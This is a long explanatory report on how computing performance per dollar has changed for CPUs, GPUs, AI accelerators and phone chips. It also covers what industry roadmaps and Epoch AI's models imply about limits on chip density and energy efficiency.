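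The 42% from Byrne and colleagues is probably too high as a measure of speed per dollar. In their data for 2009 to 2013, a CPU with a 10% higher score cost about 28% more (b is about 2.6). Buyers pay a large premium for the fastest models, and the method also applies that premium to progress over time. If a new CPU is 20% faster at the same price, the cost per unit of speed falls by 17%, but the index falls by 38%. The average also depends heavily on the 64% fall between 2010 and 2011, without which it would be 32%.

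A simpler calculation gives a result between the two. According to Flamm, the SPEC scores of Intel's desktop CPUs rose by 17% a year in integer work and 25% in floating-point work from 2005 to 2016. At a constant CPU price, the cost per unit of speed would have fallen by 15% to 20% a year. Byrne and colleagues found that the average list price of new desktop CPUs fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, which would make the decline somewhat steeper. These figures are hard to reconcile with a yearly fall of 3.5%.

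### Hidden discounts and other evidence

If Intel gave larger discounts on older CPUs, actual prices fell faster than Flamm's list prices show. To test this, he compared list prices with what online shops charged for 163 desktop CPUs between 2000 and 2010. The relationship between the two did not change after 2006, which suggests that list prices remained a good guide. But Byrne and colleagues point out that small buyers may have paid the list price while computer makers got discounts. They cite a report that put Intel's rebates to the computer maker Dell at $4.3 billion from 2003 to 2007. Flamm's shop prices also end in 2010, just as Intel almost stopped changing its list prices.

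Flamm's case for a general slowdown is stronger for memory chips, whose quality is much easier to measure because buyers mainly want to store bits. The export price of South Korean DRAM fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2% a year until 2016. The yearly fall in flash memory prices slowed from 27% to 13%. Foundry prices for wafers of a given quality fell by 16% in 2005 but only by 8% in 2010. These figures support Flamm's view that improvements in manufacturing no longer reduce costs as they used to. They don't show how fast CPUs got cheaper, because a better design can make a CPU faster at the same manufacturing cost.

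In *A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors*, government statisticians Sawyer and So (2017) link the slowdown in the official index since 2009 to a change in pricing by a major producer. According to Flamm, their index fell as rapidly as that of Byrne and colleagues when they used only SPEC scores, but much more slowly when they added technical features. They also found that Intel's CPUs usually sell best after their first year, so an index based on first-year prices gives too much weight to the months when few people buy them.

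For the official index, the Bureau of Labor Statistics now combines the two approaches, adjusting desktop CPU prices with a hedonic model that always includes a performance benchmark and adds technical features if they improve the fit. The choice of method matters even more than before because Intel's prices now change mostly when a new model replaces an old one. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) reports the same pattern for CPUs in general.

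### CPU performance per dollar

Dividing a benchmark score by the price avoids most of these difficulties, although it ignores everything the benchmark doesn't test. Bergal did this for the research group AI Impacts in *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price*, using multi-core scores from Geekbench 5 and prices adjusted for inflation. Bergal took the 95th percentile of each year to follow the best-value CPUs without relying on a single bargain. From 2006 to 2020 this score per dollar grew by about 16% a year, doubling every 4.7 years. That means the price of a given performance fell by 14% a year, close to the 15% to 20% estimated above from SPEC scores. At 16% a year, a tenfold gain in performance per dollar takes almost 16 years. Bergal cites an estimate that the same gain took 5.6 to 7.7 years between 1940 and 2008, depending on the kind of arithmetic.

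Bergal's series ends in 2020, and the best later figures are for servers. Steinert and colleagues found that the price-performance of AMD's server CPUs rose 1.7-fold from 2017 to 2025, or 7% a year. Server and desktop CPUs carry different profit margins, so comparing this rate with Bergal's doesn't prove that progress slowed after 2020. But in both markets, CPU price-performance has improved at well below the pace of Moore's law.

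### GPU performance per dollar

GPU price-performance has grown about twice as fast as that of desktop CPUs. In 2022 Epoch AI analysed 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia and found that peak FP32 speed per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years between 2006 and 2021, or grown 33% a year. Earlier estimates of the doubling time ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, partly because they used less data. The result for FP16 was almost the same, but only 91 GPUs had a known price and FP16 speed.

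Del Sozzo and colleagues' study of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs extends the record to 2025 and separates speed from price. The FP16 speed of the fastest GPU of each year grew by 68.7% a year, and its launch price by 22.7%. Growth in speed per dollar follows from dividing one growth factor by the other:

1.687 / 1.227 = 1.37

A dollar therefore bought about 37% more speed each year. This figure comes from dividing the growth factor for speed by the growth factor for price; subtracting the percentages would wrongly give 46%. At 22.7% a year, a price rises about 40-fold in 18 years, and close to 40% of the growth in speed, on a logarithmic scale, was matched by higher prices.

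Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per dollar grew slightly faster across all the datacentre GPUs with known prices, because average prices rose by only 14.8% a year.

| Measure per dollar | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed, 470 GPUs (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| FP32 speed, Nvidia datacentre GPUs (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
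| FP16 speed, Nvidia datacentre GPUs (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Memory size, same GPUs | 2007–2025 | 9% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth, same GPUs | 2007–2025 | 8% | 9.2 years |
| Peak speed × bits, weighted by spending (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

A third estimate agrees with the FP32 results. The economist Martin Baily and colleagues found that the price of FP32 speed fell by about 24% a year across many kinds of GPU. At that rate, a dollar buys 1 / 0.76, or about 1.32, times as much speed as it did a year earlier, a gain of about 32%.

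Del Sozzo and colleagues' price data are incomplete because Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for its top GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. The researchers found no reliable price for about a third of the models and left them out. They also didn't adjust for inflation. If inflation averaged 2.5% a year, the growth in FP16 speed per dollar would be 44% instead of 41%.

### What AI companies actually bought

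Averaging over GPU models gives one that hardly anyone buys the same weight as one that sells in the millions. Epoch AI avoided this in a later analysis by estimating quarterly unit sales of 24 AI chips from 2023 to 2025. It then divided the combined performance of all chips sold in each quarter by the total spent on them, adjusted for inflation. To compare number formats, it multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves measured performance unchanged.

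By this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to about 100% a year as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell chips accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. The average improved mainly because buyers moved to better chips, while the price of each chip changed little. Even the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

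Three years, with only one change of generation, is too short a period to establish a trend. The estimated growth rate also depends on how one fits the curve. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or only 40% a year.

Epoch AI's comparison over a longer period also gives growth of 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 cost about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and had about 200 times the performance, which is 37 times the performance per dollar. However, the 200-fold gain appears to be based on FP4, in which this GPU is unusually fast. Nvidia's B300, which uses the same GPU, reaches 14,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 but only 4,500 in FP8. Multiplying each figure by its number of bits gives 56,000 and 36,000. For a customer who needs 8-bit numbers, the gain since the P100 is about 120-fold, and performance per dollar has grown by about 41% a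 year.

A chip's price depends partly on the seller's profit margin. In Epoch AI's data, the TPU v6e, an AI chip that Google designed for its own data centres, offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI bases the TPU's price on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's high profit margin. If competition forced Nvidia to accept a lower margin, AI computing could become much cheaper without any improvement in the chips.

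Memory bandwidth has become cheaper much more slowly than arithmetic. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, bandwidth per dollar grew only about 8% a year, a rate at which it takes more than nine years to double. Bandwidth limits the speed at which a language model generates text for a single user, so the cost of that work has fallen far less than the price of peak FLOP/s.

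## Does the answer depend on the price segment?

The fastest chips have improved much more than cheap ones, but they have also become much more expensive. The segments are closer together in speed per dollar, and the most expensive models sometimes do worse than cheaper ones. The cheapest phone chips are the main exception, because some of them have hardly changed in years.

### Which chips to count

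Performance trends can differ greatly depending on which chips are included, even when nobody makes a mistake. Common choices are the fastest chip of each year, the best-value chip of each year, every model released, and the chips people own.

Suppose a company sells three chips in 2020 and replaces all of them in 2025:

| Chip | Speed, 2020 | Price, 2020 | Speed, 2025 | Price, 2025 | Share of buyers |
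|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 10 | $100 | 15 | $100 | 60% |
| Mid-range | 30 | $200 | 60 | $250 | 30% |
| Top | 50 | $500 | 280 | $2,100 | 10% |

In 2020 everyone owns a new chip. By 2025 half the owners have bought a replacement in the same segment, and the rest still use their old one.

| Measure | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the fastest chip | ×5.6 | 41% |
| Speed of all models, counted equally (geometric mean) | ×2.6 | 21% |
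| Average speed of the chips people own | ×1.9 | 13% |
| Speed per dollar of the best-value chip | ×1.6 | 10% |
| Speed per dollar of the fastest chip | ×1.3 | 6% |

The fastest chips have kept pace with Moore's law in speed, but their speed per dollar has grown so slowly that, by that measure, the trend is over. The average owner's speed gain has been less than half that shown on a chart of record-breaking chips, partly because few people buy the top model and many still use old ones.

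Missing data can also distort the sample. Epoch AI had speeds for 1,848 GPUs but prices for only 470 of them, and those tended to be faster. In this case the bias had little effect, since speed grew at about the same rate in both groups.

### Top and typical GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues analysed Nvidia's datacentre GPUs twice, once with all models and once with only the top model of each year. To choose the top models, they averaged each GPU's peak speeds in FP16, FP32 and FP64 and picked the GPU with the highest average each year, provided they could find its price. The top models' launch prices rose by 22.7% a year, compared with 14.8% for all models.

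Over 18 years, the top GPUs doubled their FP16 speed advantage over the typical model, but their price premium more than tripled, so their speed per dollar grew slightly more slowly. The difference matters more for memory, where growth is already slow. Memory size per dollar doubled every 8 years across all models but only every 12 years among the top models, so whether that trend has slowed or ended depends on which models are sampled.

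Epoch AI also found slower growth per dollar at the top, but it defined "top" differently. Its 57 top GPUs are those that offered the most FP32 speed per dollar in their month, so they are the best bargains rather than the fastest cards.

| GPUs in Epoch AI's data, 2006–2021 | Number | Doubling time of speed per dollar | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 |
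| All models | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 |

Over ten years, the shortest of these doubling times gives a 28-fold gain and the longest about a 10-fold gain. The best-value GPUs improved more slowly than the typical GPU, so their lead must have shrunk. At these rates, it would have halved over the 15 years.

The faster growth for machine learning GPUs probably doesn't come from better hardware. With only 26 GPUs in the sample, the difference from the overall trend is not statistically significant. Researchers also changed what they bought. The older GPUs in the sample offered average value for money, while the newest offered some of the best available. Moving from average cards to good ones makes the trend line steeper even if the hardware improves no faster. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to prefer the doubling time of about 2.5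 years.

### A mid-range gaming card over nine years

Nvidia's gaming cards with names ending in "60" have been its standard mid-range models for years, so they show what someone with a fixed budget could buy. Their launch prices are given in 2025 dollars, adjusted using the US consumer price index.

| Card | Launch | Launch price | In 2025 dollars | Peak FP32 speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
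| GTX 1060 | July 2016 | $249 | $333 | 4.4 | 6 GB |
| RTX 2060 | January 2019 | $349 | $446 | 6.5 | 6 GB |
| RTX 3060 | February 2021 | $329 | $402 | 12.7 | 12 GB |
| RTX 4060 | June 2023 | $299 | $315 | 15.1 | 8 GB |
| RTX 5060 | May 2025 | $299 | $299 | 19.2 | 8 GB |

From the GTX 1060 to the RTX 5060, peak speed per dollar rose 4.9-fold, or 20% a year. Players gained less. The RTX 2060 ran games roughly 60% faster than the GTX 1060, and each later card was about 20% faster than the one before. Together with the lower real price, that gives

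1.6 × 1.2³ × (333 / 299) = 3.1

This is growth of about 14% a year, or a doubling every five and a half years. Memory per dollar grew by less than 5% a year, which is slow enough to count as the end of that trend. The RTX 4060 had a third less memory than its predecessor.

Performance rose much faster among the most expensive gaming cards. The GTX 1080 Ti of 2017 cost $699 and peaked at 11.3 TFLOP/s, while the RTX 5090 of 2025 cost $1,999 and peaked at 105 TFLOP/s.

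| Gaming cards | Peak speed | Price after inflation | Peak speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60" models, 2016–2025 | +18% a year | −1% a year | +20% a year |
| GTX 1080 Ti to RTX 5090, 2017–2025 | +33% a year | +10% a year | +20% a year |

The equal rates in the last column depend on the starting point. Nvidia's Titan X of 2016 was slightly slower than the GTX 1080 Ti but cost $1,200. If we start from the Titan X instead, speed per dollar in the top segment grew by 27% a year. The GTX 1080 Ti was unusually good value for a top model, so starting from it makes later progress look slow.

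Cards with similar names aren't always comparable across generations either. The GTX 1060 had 36% as many FP32 units as the GTX 1080 Ti, but the RTX 5060 has only 18% as many as the RTX 5090. The die shrank from 445 mm² in the RTX 2060 to 159 mm² in the RTX 4060. Nvidia kept the price of its "60" cards down partly by giving buyers less silicon, so the trend across the series reflects both technical progress and Nvidia's decisions about what counts as mid-range.

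Launch prices are also a poor guide during a shortage. In 2021 resellers often asked more than twice the launch price for an RTX 3060. At twice the launch price, the card offered about 20% less game speed per dollar than the GTX 1060 had at its own launch five years earlier.

Expensive memory can have a similar but smaller effect, and it hurts cheap cards most. Adding $50 to the price of a $299 card would cut its speed per dollar by 14%, which is more than a year's progress for this line. The same $50 would cut the speed per dollar of a $1,999 card by only 2%.

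### Desktop CPUs from budget to top

Intel's desktop CPUs show a similar pattern. The table compares its models from January 2017 with their successors from late 2023 and early 2024. The newer mid-range and top chips combine large cores with small ones that use less power and chip area.

| Segment | Older chip | Newer chip | Cores | Top clock (GHz) | List price | Price after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
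| Budget | i3-7100 | i3-14100 | 2 to 4 | 3.9 to 4.7 | $117 to $134 | −10% |
| Mid-range | i5-7600K | i5-14600K | 4 to 14 (6 large) | 4.2 to 5.3 | $242 to $319 | +4% |
| Top | i7-7700K | i9-14900K | 4 to 24 (8 large) | 4.5 to 6.0 | $339 to $589 | +37% |

Single-thread performance has improved by similar amounts in all price segments, because Intel uses closely related cores in all of them. Clock speeds rose by 21% in the budget chip and 33% in the top one, and most programs gain about equally from the better core design.

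Throughput improved far more at the top of the range. If a small core does half the work of a large one, the budget chip now has the equivalent of twice as many cores as before, the mid-range chip 2.5 times as many and the top chip four times as many. Dividing by the change in price narrows the gap, giving factors of 2.2, 2.4 and 2.9. Unlike in datacentre GPUs, the top still gained the most, partly because Intel had kept its mainstream chips at four cores for so long.

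### Did the average PC get slower?

In early 2025 the average speed of PCs tested with PassMark's CPU benchmark appeared to fall. PassMark, a software company, collects results from people who run the benchmark on their own Windows computers. Its averages had risen every year since 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *PassMark sees the first yearly drop in average CPU performance* (2025).

| | Average score, 2024 | Average score, early 2025 | Change | Change in the previous year |
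|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops | 26,436 | 26,311 | −0.5% | +9.5% |
| Laptops | 14,632 | 14,130 | −3.4% | +13.9% |

The gains for the previous year come from TechSpot (2025).

The shortfall against the earlier trend is larger than the drop itself. Notebookcheck's *New AMD and Intel chips fail to prevent first-time CPU performance stagnation* (2025) points out that PassMark compared about six weeks of 2025 with the whole of 2024, so the midpoints of the two periods were almost seven months apart. At the previous year's growth rate, desktop scores would have risen by about 5% in that time and laptop scores by 7% to 8%. Desktops therefore fell about 5% short of the trend and laptops about 10%.

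However, six weeks of results may come from a different mix of people than a full year of results. PassMark received 47,810 desktop results in that time, about twice as many per month as in 2024, and the monthly rate for laptops also roughly doubled. If more people were running the test, many of the newcomers may have had ordinary PCs instead of the fast ones that enthusiasts like to measure.

A few extreme machines can also move the average. A workstation with AMD's 96-core Threadripper Pro 7995WX scores roughly 150,000 points. Replacing just 50 such machines with average desktops in a sample of 47,810 would lower the mean by about 130 points, slightly more than the whole desktop drop. PassMark's average is therefore weak evidence for changes of half a percent. The laptop drop is harder to dismiss, because no laptop model scores that far above the average.

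PassMark suggested that people were buying cheaper or more power-efficient computers, or that Windows 11 or unwanted preinstalled software was slowing computers down. TechSpot considered a plateau in AMD's and Intel's chips the simplest explanation, but a plateau would make the average level off, not fall. Even if new chips were no faster than the previous year's, they would still be faster than the older ones they replaced.

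Windows 11 can't easily account for the laptop result either. If a quarter of the testers had recently switched to it, their laptops would each have to become 40% slower to lower the average by 10%. TechSpot notes that the difference between Windows 10 and 11 is usually considered marginal.

A shift towards cheaper and more efficient machines fits the drop better, since it would affect laptops most. Sales later in 2025 are consistent with such a shift. The market research firm Gartner reported that PC shipments rose by 9.1% that year as people replaced computers to move to Windows 11, and that average prices at the end of the year were stable or slightly lower. People who replace a computer because its operating system is losing support have little reason to choose a fast one. This evidence is indirect, though, and dates from after the drop.

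### Memory prices and the PCs people own

By late 2026 AI datacentres had driven up the price of memory, which was making PCs worse in a way unrelated to their CPUs. *PC's with 64GB of RAM plummet 18% as memory prices soar* (Liu, 2026) reports that PCs with 64 GB became 18% less common within a year, based on data from CPU-Z, a program that identifies a computer's parts. DDR4, an older and cheaper type of memory, also made a comeback.

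This demand raised the price of older CPUs. heise online's *PC sales increase in 2025 despite customs chaos and RAM shortage* found that AMD's Ryzen 7 5700X, an eight-core chip that works with DDR4, rose from €130 in September 2025 to over €170. Intel's i5-14500, which also supports DDR4, went from €230 to €290. Prices of the newest CPUs, which need the more expensive DDR5, stayed the same. A buyer of the 5700X got about 24% less speed per euro than a few months earlier, a change that launch prices don't show.

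Whole computers have become more expensive too. IDC's *Historical*, a review of the PC market in early 2026, forecast that average PC prices would rise by 18.3% that year, with no real relief from the memory shortage before the end of 2027. If every PC became 18.3% more expensive without getting faster, speed per dollar would fall by 15%. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the average price also rises when fewer cheap models are sold. *New PC purchases see sharpest drop in nearly three years* (Morales, 2026) reports a forecast that budget laptops would be hit hard. If fewer people can afford slow, cheap PCs, the average speed of new PCs could rise in 2026 even if no model gets faster.

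### Budget and flagship phones

The fastest phones of 2026 are about eight times as fast as the slowest new ones in CPU tests. The scores below come from PhoneArena's *Phone Performance Test Results*, which uses Geekbench.

| Phone | Chip | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro | Apple A20 Pro | 4,030 | 11,311 |
| Samsung Galaxy A57 | Exynos 1680 | 1,229 | 4,371 |
| Nothing Phone (4b) | Snapdragon 6 Gen 4 | 954 | 3,161 |
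| Redmi Note 17 Pro | Snapdragon 6s Gen 4 | 725 | 2,193 |
| Redmi Note 17 | Snapdragon 4 Gen 4 | 480 | 1,415 |

The result is similar in AnTuTu, a benchmark that combines CPU, graphics and memory tests. In 2026 the Philippine site YugaTech listed AnTuTu scores from about 3.61 million down to 0.41 million, a ninefold gap, although the list includes the Apple M5, a tablet and laptop chip.

The graphics gap between expensive and cheap phones depends on how long the test lasts. The iPhone 18 Pro scored 3,945 at its best in a 20-minute run and 2,307 at its worst, once it had heated up. The Tecno Camon Slim, the slowest phone for which PhoneArena gives a graphics result, scored 281 at best and 277 at worst, because a cheap chip draws so little power that it hardly needs to slow down. The iPhone was 14 times as fast in a short burst but only about eight times as fast when hot.

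Individual results in this table can be far off. MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 scored 2,782 on one core in a Samsung tablet but only 1,042 in an Oppo phone, so software or power settings can matter more than the choice of chip. If a similar problem lowered the Redmi Note 17's score, the true gap is smaller than eightfold.

Comparing cheap phones with old iPhones shows roughly how far behind they are. The Galaxy A57's single-core score is 57% of the 2021 iPhone 13 Pro Max's. If we extrapolate backwards at the rate Apple's cores improved, the A57 matches an iPhone from about 2018, which puts it around eight years behind. The Redmi Note 17 matches an iPhone from 2014 or 2015, if its score is right.

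At the bottom of the market, CPU progress has sometimes stopped. MediaTek's Helio G81 Ultra, used in Xiaomi's Redmi 14C of 2024, is made on a 12 nm process and has two fast cores running at up to 2 GHz, according to Notebookcheck's *Mediatek Helio G81 Ultra vs Qualcomm Snapdragon 6s 4G Gen 1*. The Helio G80 of 2020 had the same two fast cores at the same clock speed, and Arm had introduced that core design in 2017. Meanwhile, the iPhone's single-core speed grew by about 11% a year, so its speed relative to the Helio chips rose by about half in four years.

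Slightly more expensive phones have done better. The chip in the Redmi Note 17 Pro is made on a 4 nm process, according to Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 6s Gen 4 Mobile Platform*, only a generation or two behind the flagships. But chipmakers also save money on design in this segment. TechInsights' *2025 Smartphone SoCs* (2026) reports that mid-range chips reuse existing designs, while flagship chips get new features on 3 nm processes.

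### Why cheap chips stay on older processes

An old process makes sense for a cheap chip because a new one no longer makes transistors much cheaper. A simple phone chip with two billion transistors would need 76 mm² of silicon at the density of Apple's 16 nm A10. That silicon would cost about $4.30 if a 12 nm wafer costs $4,000. The same transistors would cost about $3.30 on a 3 nm process, at the density and wafer price of the XRING 01. The saving of one dollar is an upper limit, since the analog and input/output circuits would hardly shrink.

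The maker also has to pay for a new design and new masks. If these cost $100 million more at 3 nm and the company sells 50 million chips, they add $2 to the cost of each chip, which more than cancels the saving. Reusing an old design on an old process avoids most of that cost. The newer chip would be faster and use less energy, but the maker can only recover the expense if customers pay for the improvement. That is easier with a flagship phone than with one priced from $100 to $190. More of the world's 200 best-selling models fall in that range than in any other price range, according to TechInsights' *Q1 2026 Smartphone Market*.

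TechInsights reports that memory prices are now pushing the cheapest phones off the market because their makers have little room to raise prices. This makes the average new phone faster without any progress in chips. Suppose half of all buyers choose a phone that scores 500 and the other half choose one that scores 4,000, for an average of 2,250. If the cheap phone's share falls to 40%, the average rises by 16% to 2,600, which is more than an iPhone core improves in a year.

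## How long can the gains last, and what does that mean for AI?

The longest published roadmap for chip manufacturing projects that transistor density will rise until 2038, but by less than 10% a year. Most other ways of making AI chips faster can also provide only limited further gains. Slower chip improvement would have a limited effect on AI over the next five years, because better chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in the computing used to train large models. The effect would be far larger once AI companies can no longer multiply their spending every year.

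### The industry roadmap and its moving dates

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is a forecast that engineers from chipmakers, equipment suppliers and research institutes compile for the IEEE, a professional association. It gives physical lengths as well as node names. A central measurement for logic chips is the half-pitch of the finest wires, which is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires.

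The target dates for finer wires have been postponed repeatedly. ITRS's *Lithography* (2015), part of the roadmap that preceded IRDS, projected a half-pitch of 12 nm in 2019, 10 nm in 2021 and 6 nm in 2024. IRDS's *Lithography* (2020) moved 12 nm to 2022 and 10 nm to 2025, and dropped 6 nm. It projected that wires would reach 8 nm in 2028 and then stop shrinking, and that chipmakers would turn to stacking transistors in 2031. The current roadmap puts 8 nm in 2033, five years later than the 2020 edition did, with 7 nm to follow.

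Finer lines alone would not have kept up Moore's pace even on the 2020 schedule. The area of a logic cell depends on the spacing of its wires and the spacing of its transistor gates. Between 2022 and 2028 the half-pitch was to fall from 12 to 8 nm and the gate spacing from 45 to 40 nm:

density gain = (12 / 8) × (45 / 40) = 1.69

That is a doubling in about eight years, or about 15 years if the same shrink takes until 2033. Any faster growth has to come from rearranging the circuits.

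### Stalled, or just less urgent?

One explanation for the delay is that chipmakers no longer need finer lines as badly. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) suggests that wires may be shrinking more slowly because of better cell designs and advanced packaging. One such design moves the power wiring to the back of the chip. The roadmap projects that the area per device will shrink faster than the lines.

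There is a precedent for this. Machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light were on industry roadmaps from 2001 but reached volume production only shortly before 2020. Until then, chipmakers used older machines to print fine patterns in several passes, and transistor density stayed on trend.

The other explanation is that scaling has stalled, and the density of finished chips supports it. The doubling time in phone chips has lengthened from about 2.5 years to nine or ten since 2020. This suggests that the new methods have only partly replaced finer lines, because a full replacement would have kept density rising at its old pace, as happened while the industry waited for extreme ultraviolet.

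Still, the roadmap is not a reliable guide to when progress will stop. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* describes an early IRDS white paper that predicted traditional scaling would end by about 2024, because there would be no room left for the contacts between gates. The white paper also projected that the transistor's channel would stop shrinking at about 12 nm. The 2020 edition of the roadmap projects that gates will reach that length in 2028. The date has moved back both because engineers have found ways past the predicted end and because progress has been slower than planned.

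Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main chipmakers, looks further ahead. The dimensions below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. The density column is based on gate pitch multiplied by cell height, a common proxy for logic area.

| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Logic density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 (2 nm) | 2025 | 48 | 132 | 1 |
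| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | ×1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | ×1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | ×1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | ×2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | ×3.25 |

A 3.25-fold gain in 13 years is a doubling every 7.6 years, or 9.5% growth a year. Whole chips would gain less, because SRAM and input/output circuits shrink more slowly than logic. The starting point is also optimistic for some makers, since by Tom's Hardware's figures the densest cells in Intel's 18A process take up about 26% more area than imec's N2 cells.

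### Epoch AI's forecast of the GPU limit

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* tries to put a number on how fast a GPU can get before transistors stop shrinking. The model uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Its authors started with 21 features, such as clock speed and memory size, and found that two of them, process size and number of cores, explained 95% of the variation in peak FP32 speed:

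log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

According to this equation, doubling the cores makes a GPU 89% faster. Halving the process size adds only 32% if the number of cores stays the same, so smaller transistors help mainly by making room for more cores.

The model then extends both trends into the future, with a limit on each. Process size can fall to between about 0.7 and 3 nm, where 0.7 nm is little more than the width of a silicon atom. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until they reach a minimum based on past GPUs, which had as few as about 600,000 transistors per core. In the median of 1,000 runs with different limits and growth rates, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Peak speed levels off at 100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s, sometime between 2027 and 2035.

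GPUs have already passed the bottom of that range. Nvidia's RTX 5090 reached 105 TFLOP/s in 2025, and Rubin reaches 130 with two dies. Epoch AI found that the speed of top GPUs doubled every 2.69 years. At that rate, going from 130 to 1,000 TFLOP/s, the top of the range, would take until 2034.

The model seems to underestimate the performance of recent GPUs. For the RTX 5090, with 21,760 cores on a 5 nm-class process, the equation gives about 60 TFLOP/s, little more than half the real figure. Part of the difference comes from the card's 2.4 GHz clock speed. The model omits clock speed because it had barely changed for years.

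A more serious problem is that the model applies a physical limit to a marketing label. It uses process size to approximate transistor size, which was reasonable while the two shrank together. But in the 2020 roadmap, the node labels keep falling to "0.7 nm" in 2034, while the wires stay at 8 nm and the gates at 12 nm from 2028. Imec's roadmap includes a "0.3 nm" generation, which would be smaller than an atom if the label were an actual measurement. The projected dates therefore depend partly on how chipmakers name their processes.

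The forecast also leaves out tensor cores and stacked chips. Rubin's tensor cores reach 4,000 TFLOP/s in FP16, four times the model's highest limit for ordinary FP32 arithmetic. The model helps estimate how fast general-purpose GPU arithmetic can become, but it is of very little use for predicting AI performance.

### Is the limit density or energy?

In 2021 two writers on computing hardware, Jacob Cannell and the pseudonymous Veedrac, debated what would limit GPUs. Veedrac thought that people underestimated how much denser chips could get. In Epoch AI's summary of the argument, density could probably still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking worked. The lower figure came from the roadmap of the time, which Veedrac took to imply about a billion transistors per mm² by 2028. Rubin has about 210 million per mm², so density would have to rise almost fivefold in two years to get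 there.

Cannell replied that transistor density was the wrong measure, because GPUs were already limited by energy. If the number of transistors doubles but each uses as much energy as before, the chip overheats unless half of them are idle. Engineers call these idle transistors dark silicon. On this view, Nvidia was dividing its chips into specialised units because it could not run everything at once. Cannell added that most of the energy goes into moving data along wires, and better transistors do little to reduce that.

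Veedrac answered that GPUs run at clock speeds where extra power adds very little speed. Halving the power of a top desktop GPU reduces its performance only slightly, which is why Nvidia can sell the same dies in laptops. A maker with twice as many transistors could run them all more slowly and still get more performance overall. Veedrac also explained specialised units differently, saying they do more work per transistor as well as per watt.

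This reply is correct, but slower clocks can save only so much power. Once designers have lowered the voltage as far as the transistors allow, power rises in proportion to the number of transistors. Veedrac conceded that exponential growth would soon use up the saving.

Later developments give each of them some support. Cannell had pointed out that 350 watts was already a lot for a graphics card and that a 3,000-watt card would be unsellable. Datacentre GPUs have since passed 1,000 watts, so the power limit depended partly on what customers would pay to supply and cool. But makers would not have raised power so much if they could have got the same speed from density alone. Energy now seems to limit AI chips more than density does, although density seems to be the tighter limit on reducing the cost of on-chip memory.

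Cannell also gave a 65% chance that GPUs and similar chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. Cannell expected only a factor of two from better manufacturing and a factor of five from low-precision matrix units. Veedrac was more pessimistic.

A rough assessment of the forecast about four years later, which relied on an AI model's estimate, put the gain at 2.9 times in FP16 and 8-bit integers and extrapolated it to about eight times by 2028. Steady growth at the same pace would give only about 6.4 times after seven years, so the forecast will probably fail if the number format stays the same.

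The verdict changes if gains from lower-precision number formats count. The 400-watt version of Nvidia's A100 does 0.78 trillion FP16 operations per joule, while the B300 does 2.0 trillion in FP16 and 12.7 trillion in FP4. Efficiency therefore improves by a factor of 2.6 for a customer who stays with FP16 and by a factor of 16 for one who can switch to FP4. Cannell explicitly expected most of the gain to come from low-precision units, so it seems fair to count at least part of the gain from changing formats.

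### What is left to improve

Stacked transistors are the main hope for increasing density. A logic gate needs two types of transistor, which now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) places one above the other. Imec expects it to become viable with the A7 generation in 2033, but based on imec's dimensions, A7 is only 22% denser than A10. Stacking also sends more heat through the same surface.

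Manufacturing will be harder as well. Each extra layer needs its own printing steps, and a defect in any of them can ruin the chip. IRDS estimates that the defect rate per exposure would have to fall roughly tenfold with each generation, many times faster than it does now. Flash memory already has well over a hundred layers, but its methods are hard to apply to logic. Flash uses relatively large features, and its makers etch holes through many layers at once, while logic needs finer and much less regular patterns. More layers can therefore make a chip denser without making its transistors cheaper.

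The newest chip-printing machines, called "high-NA" machines, print finer lines because they collect light from a wider angle, but they cover only 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm², in one exposure. Nvidia's largest dies are almost twice that size, so designers would have to join two exposures precisely or split the GPU into more dies.

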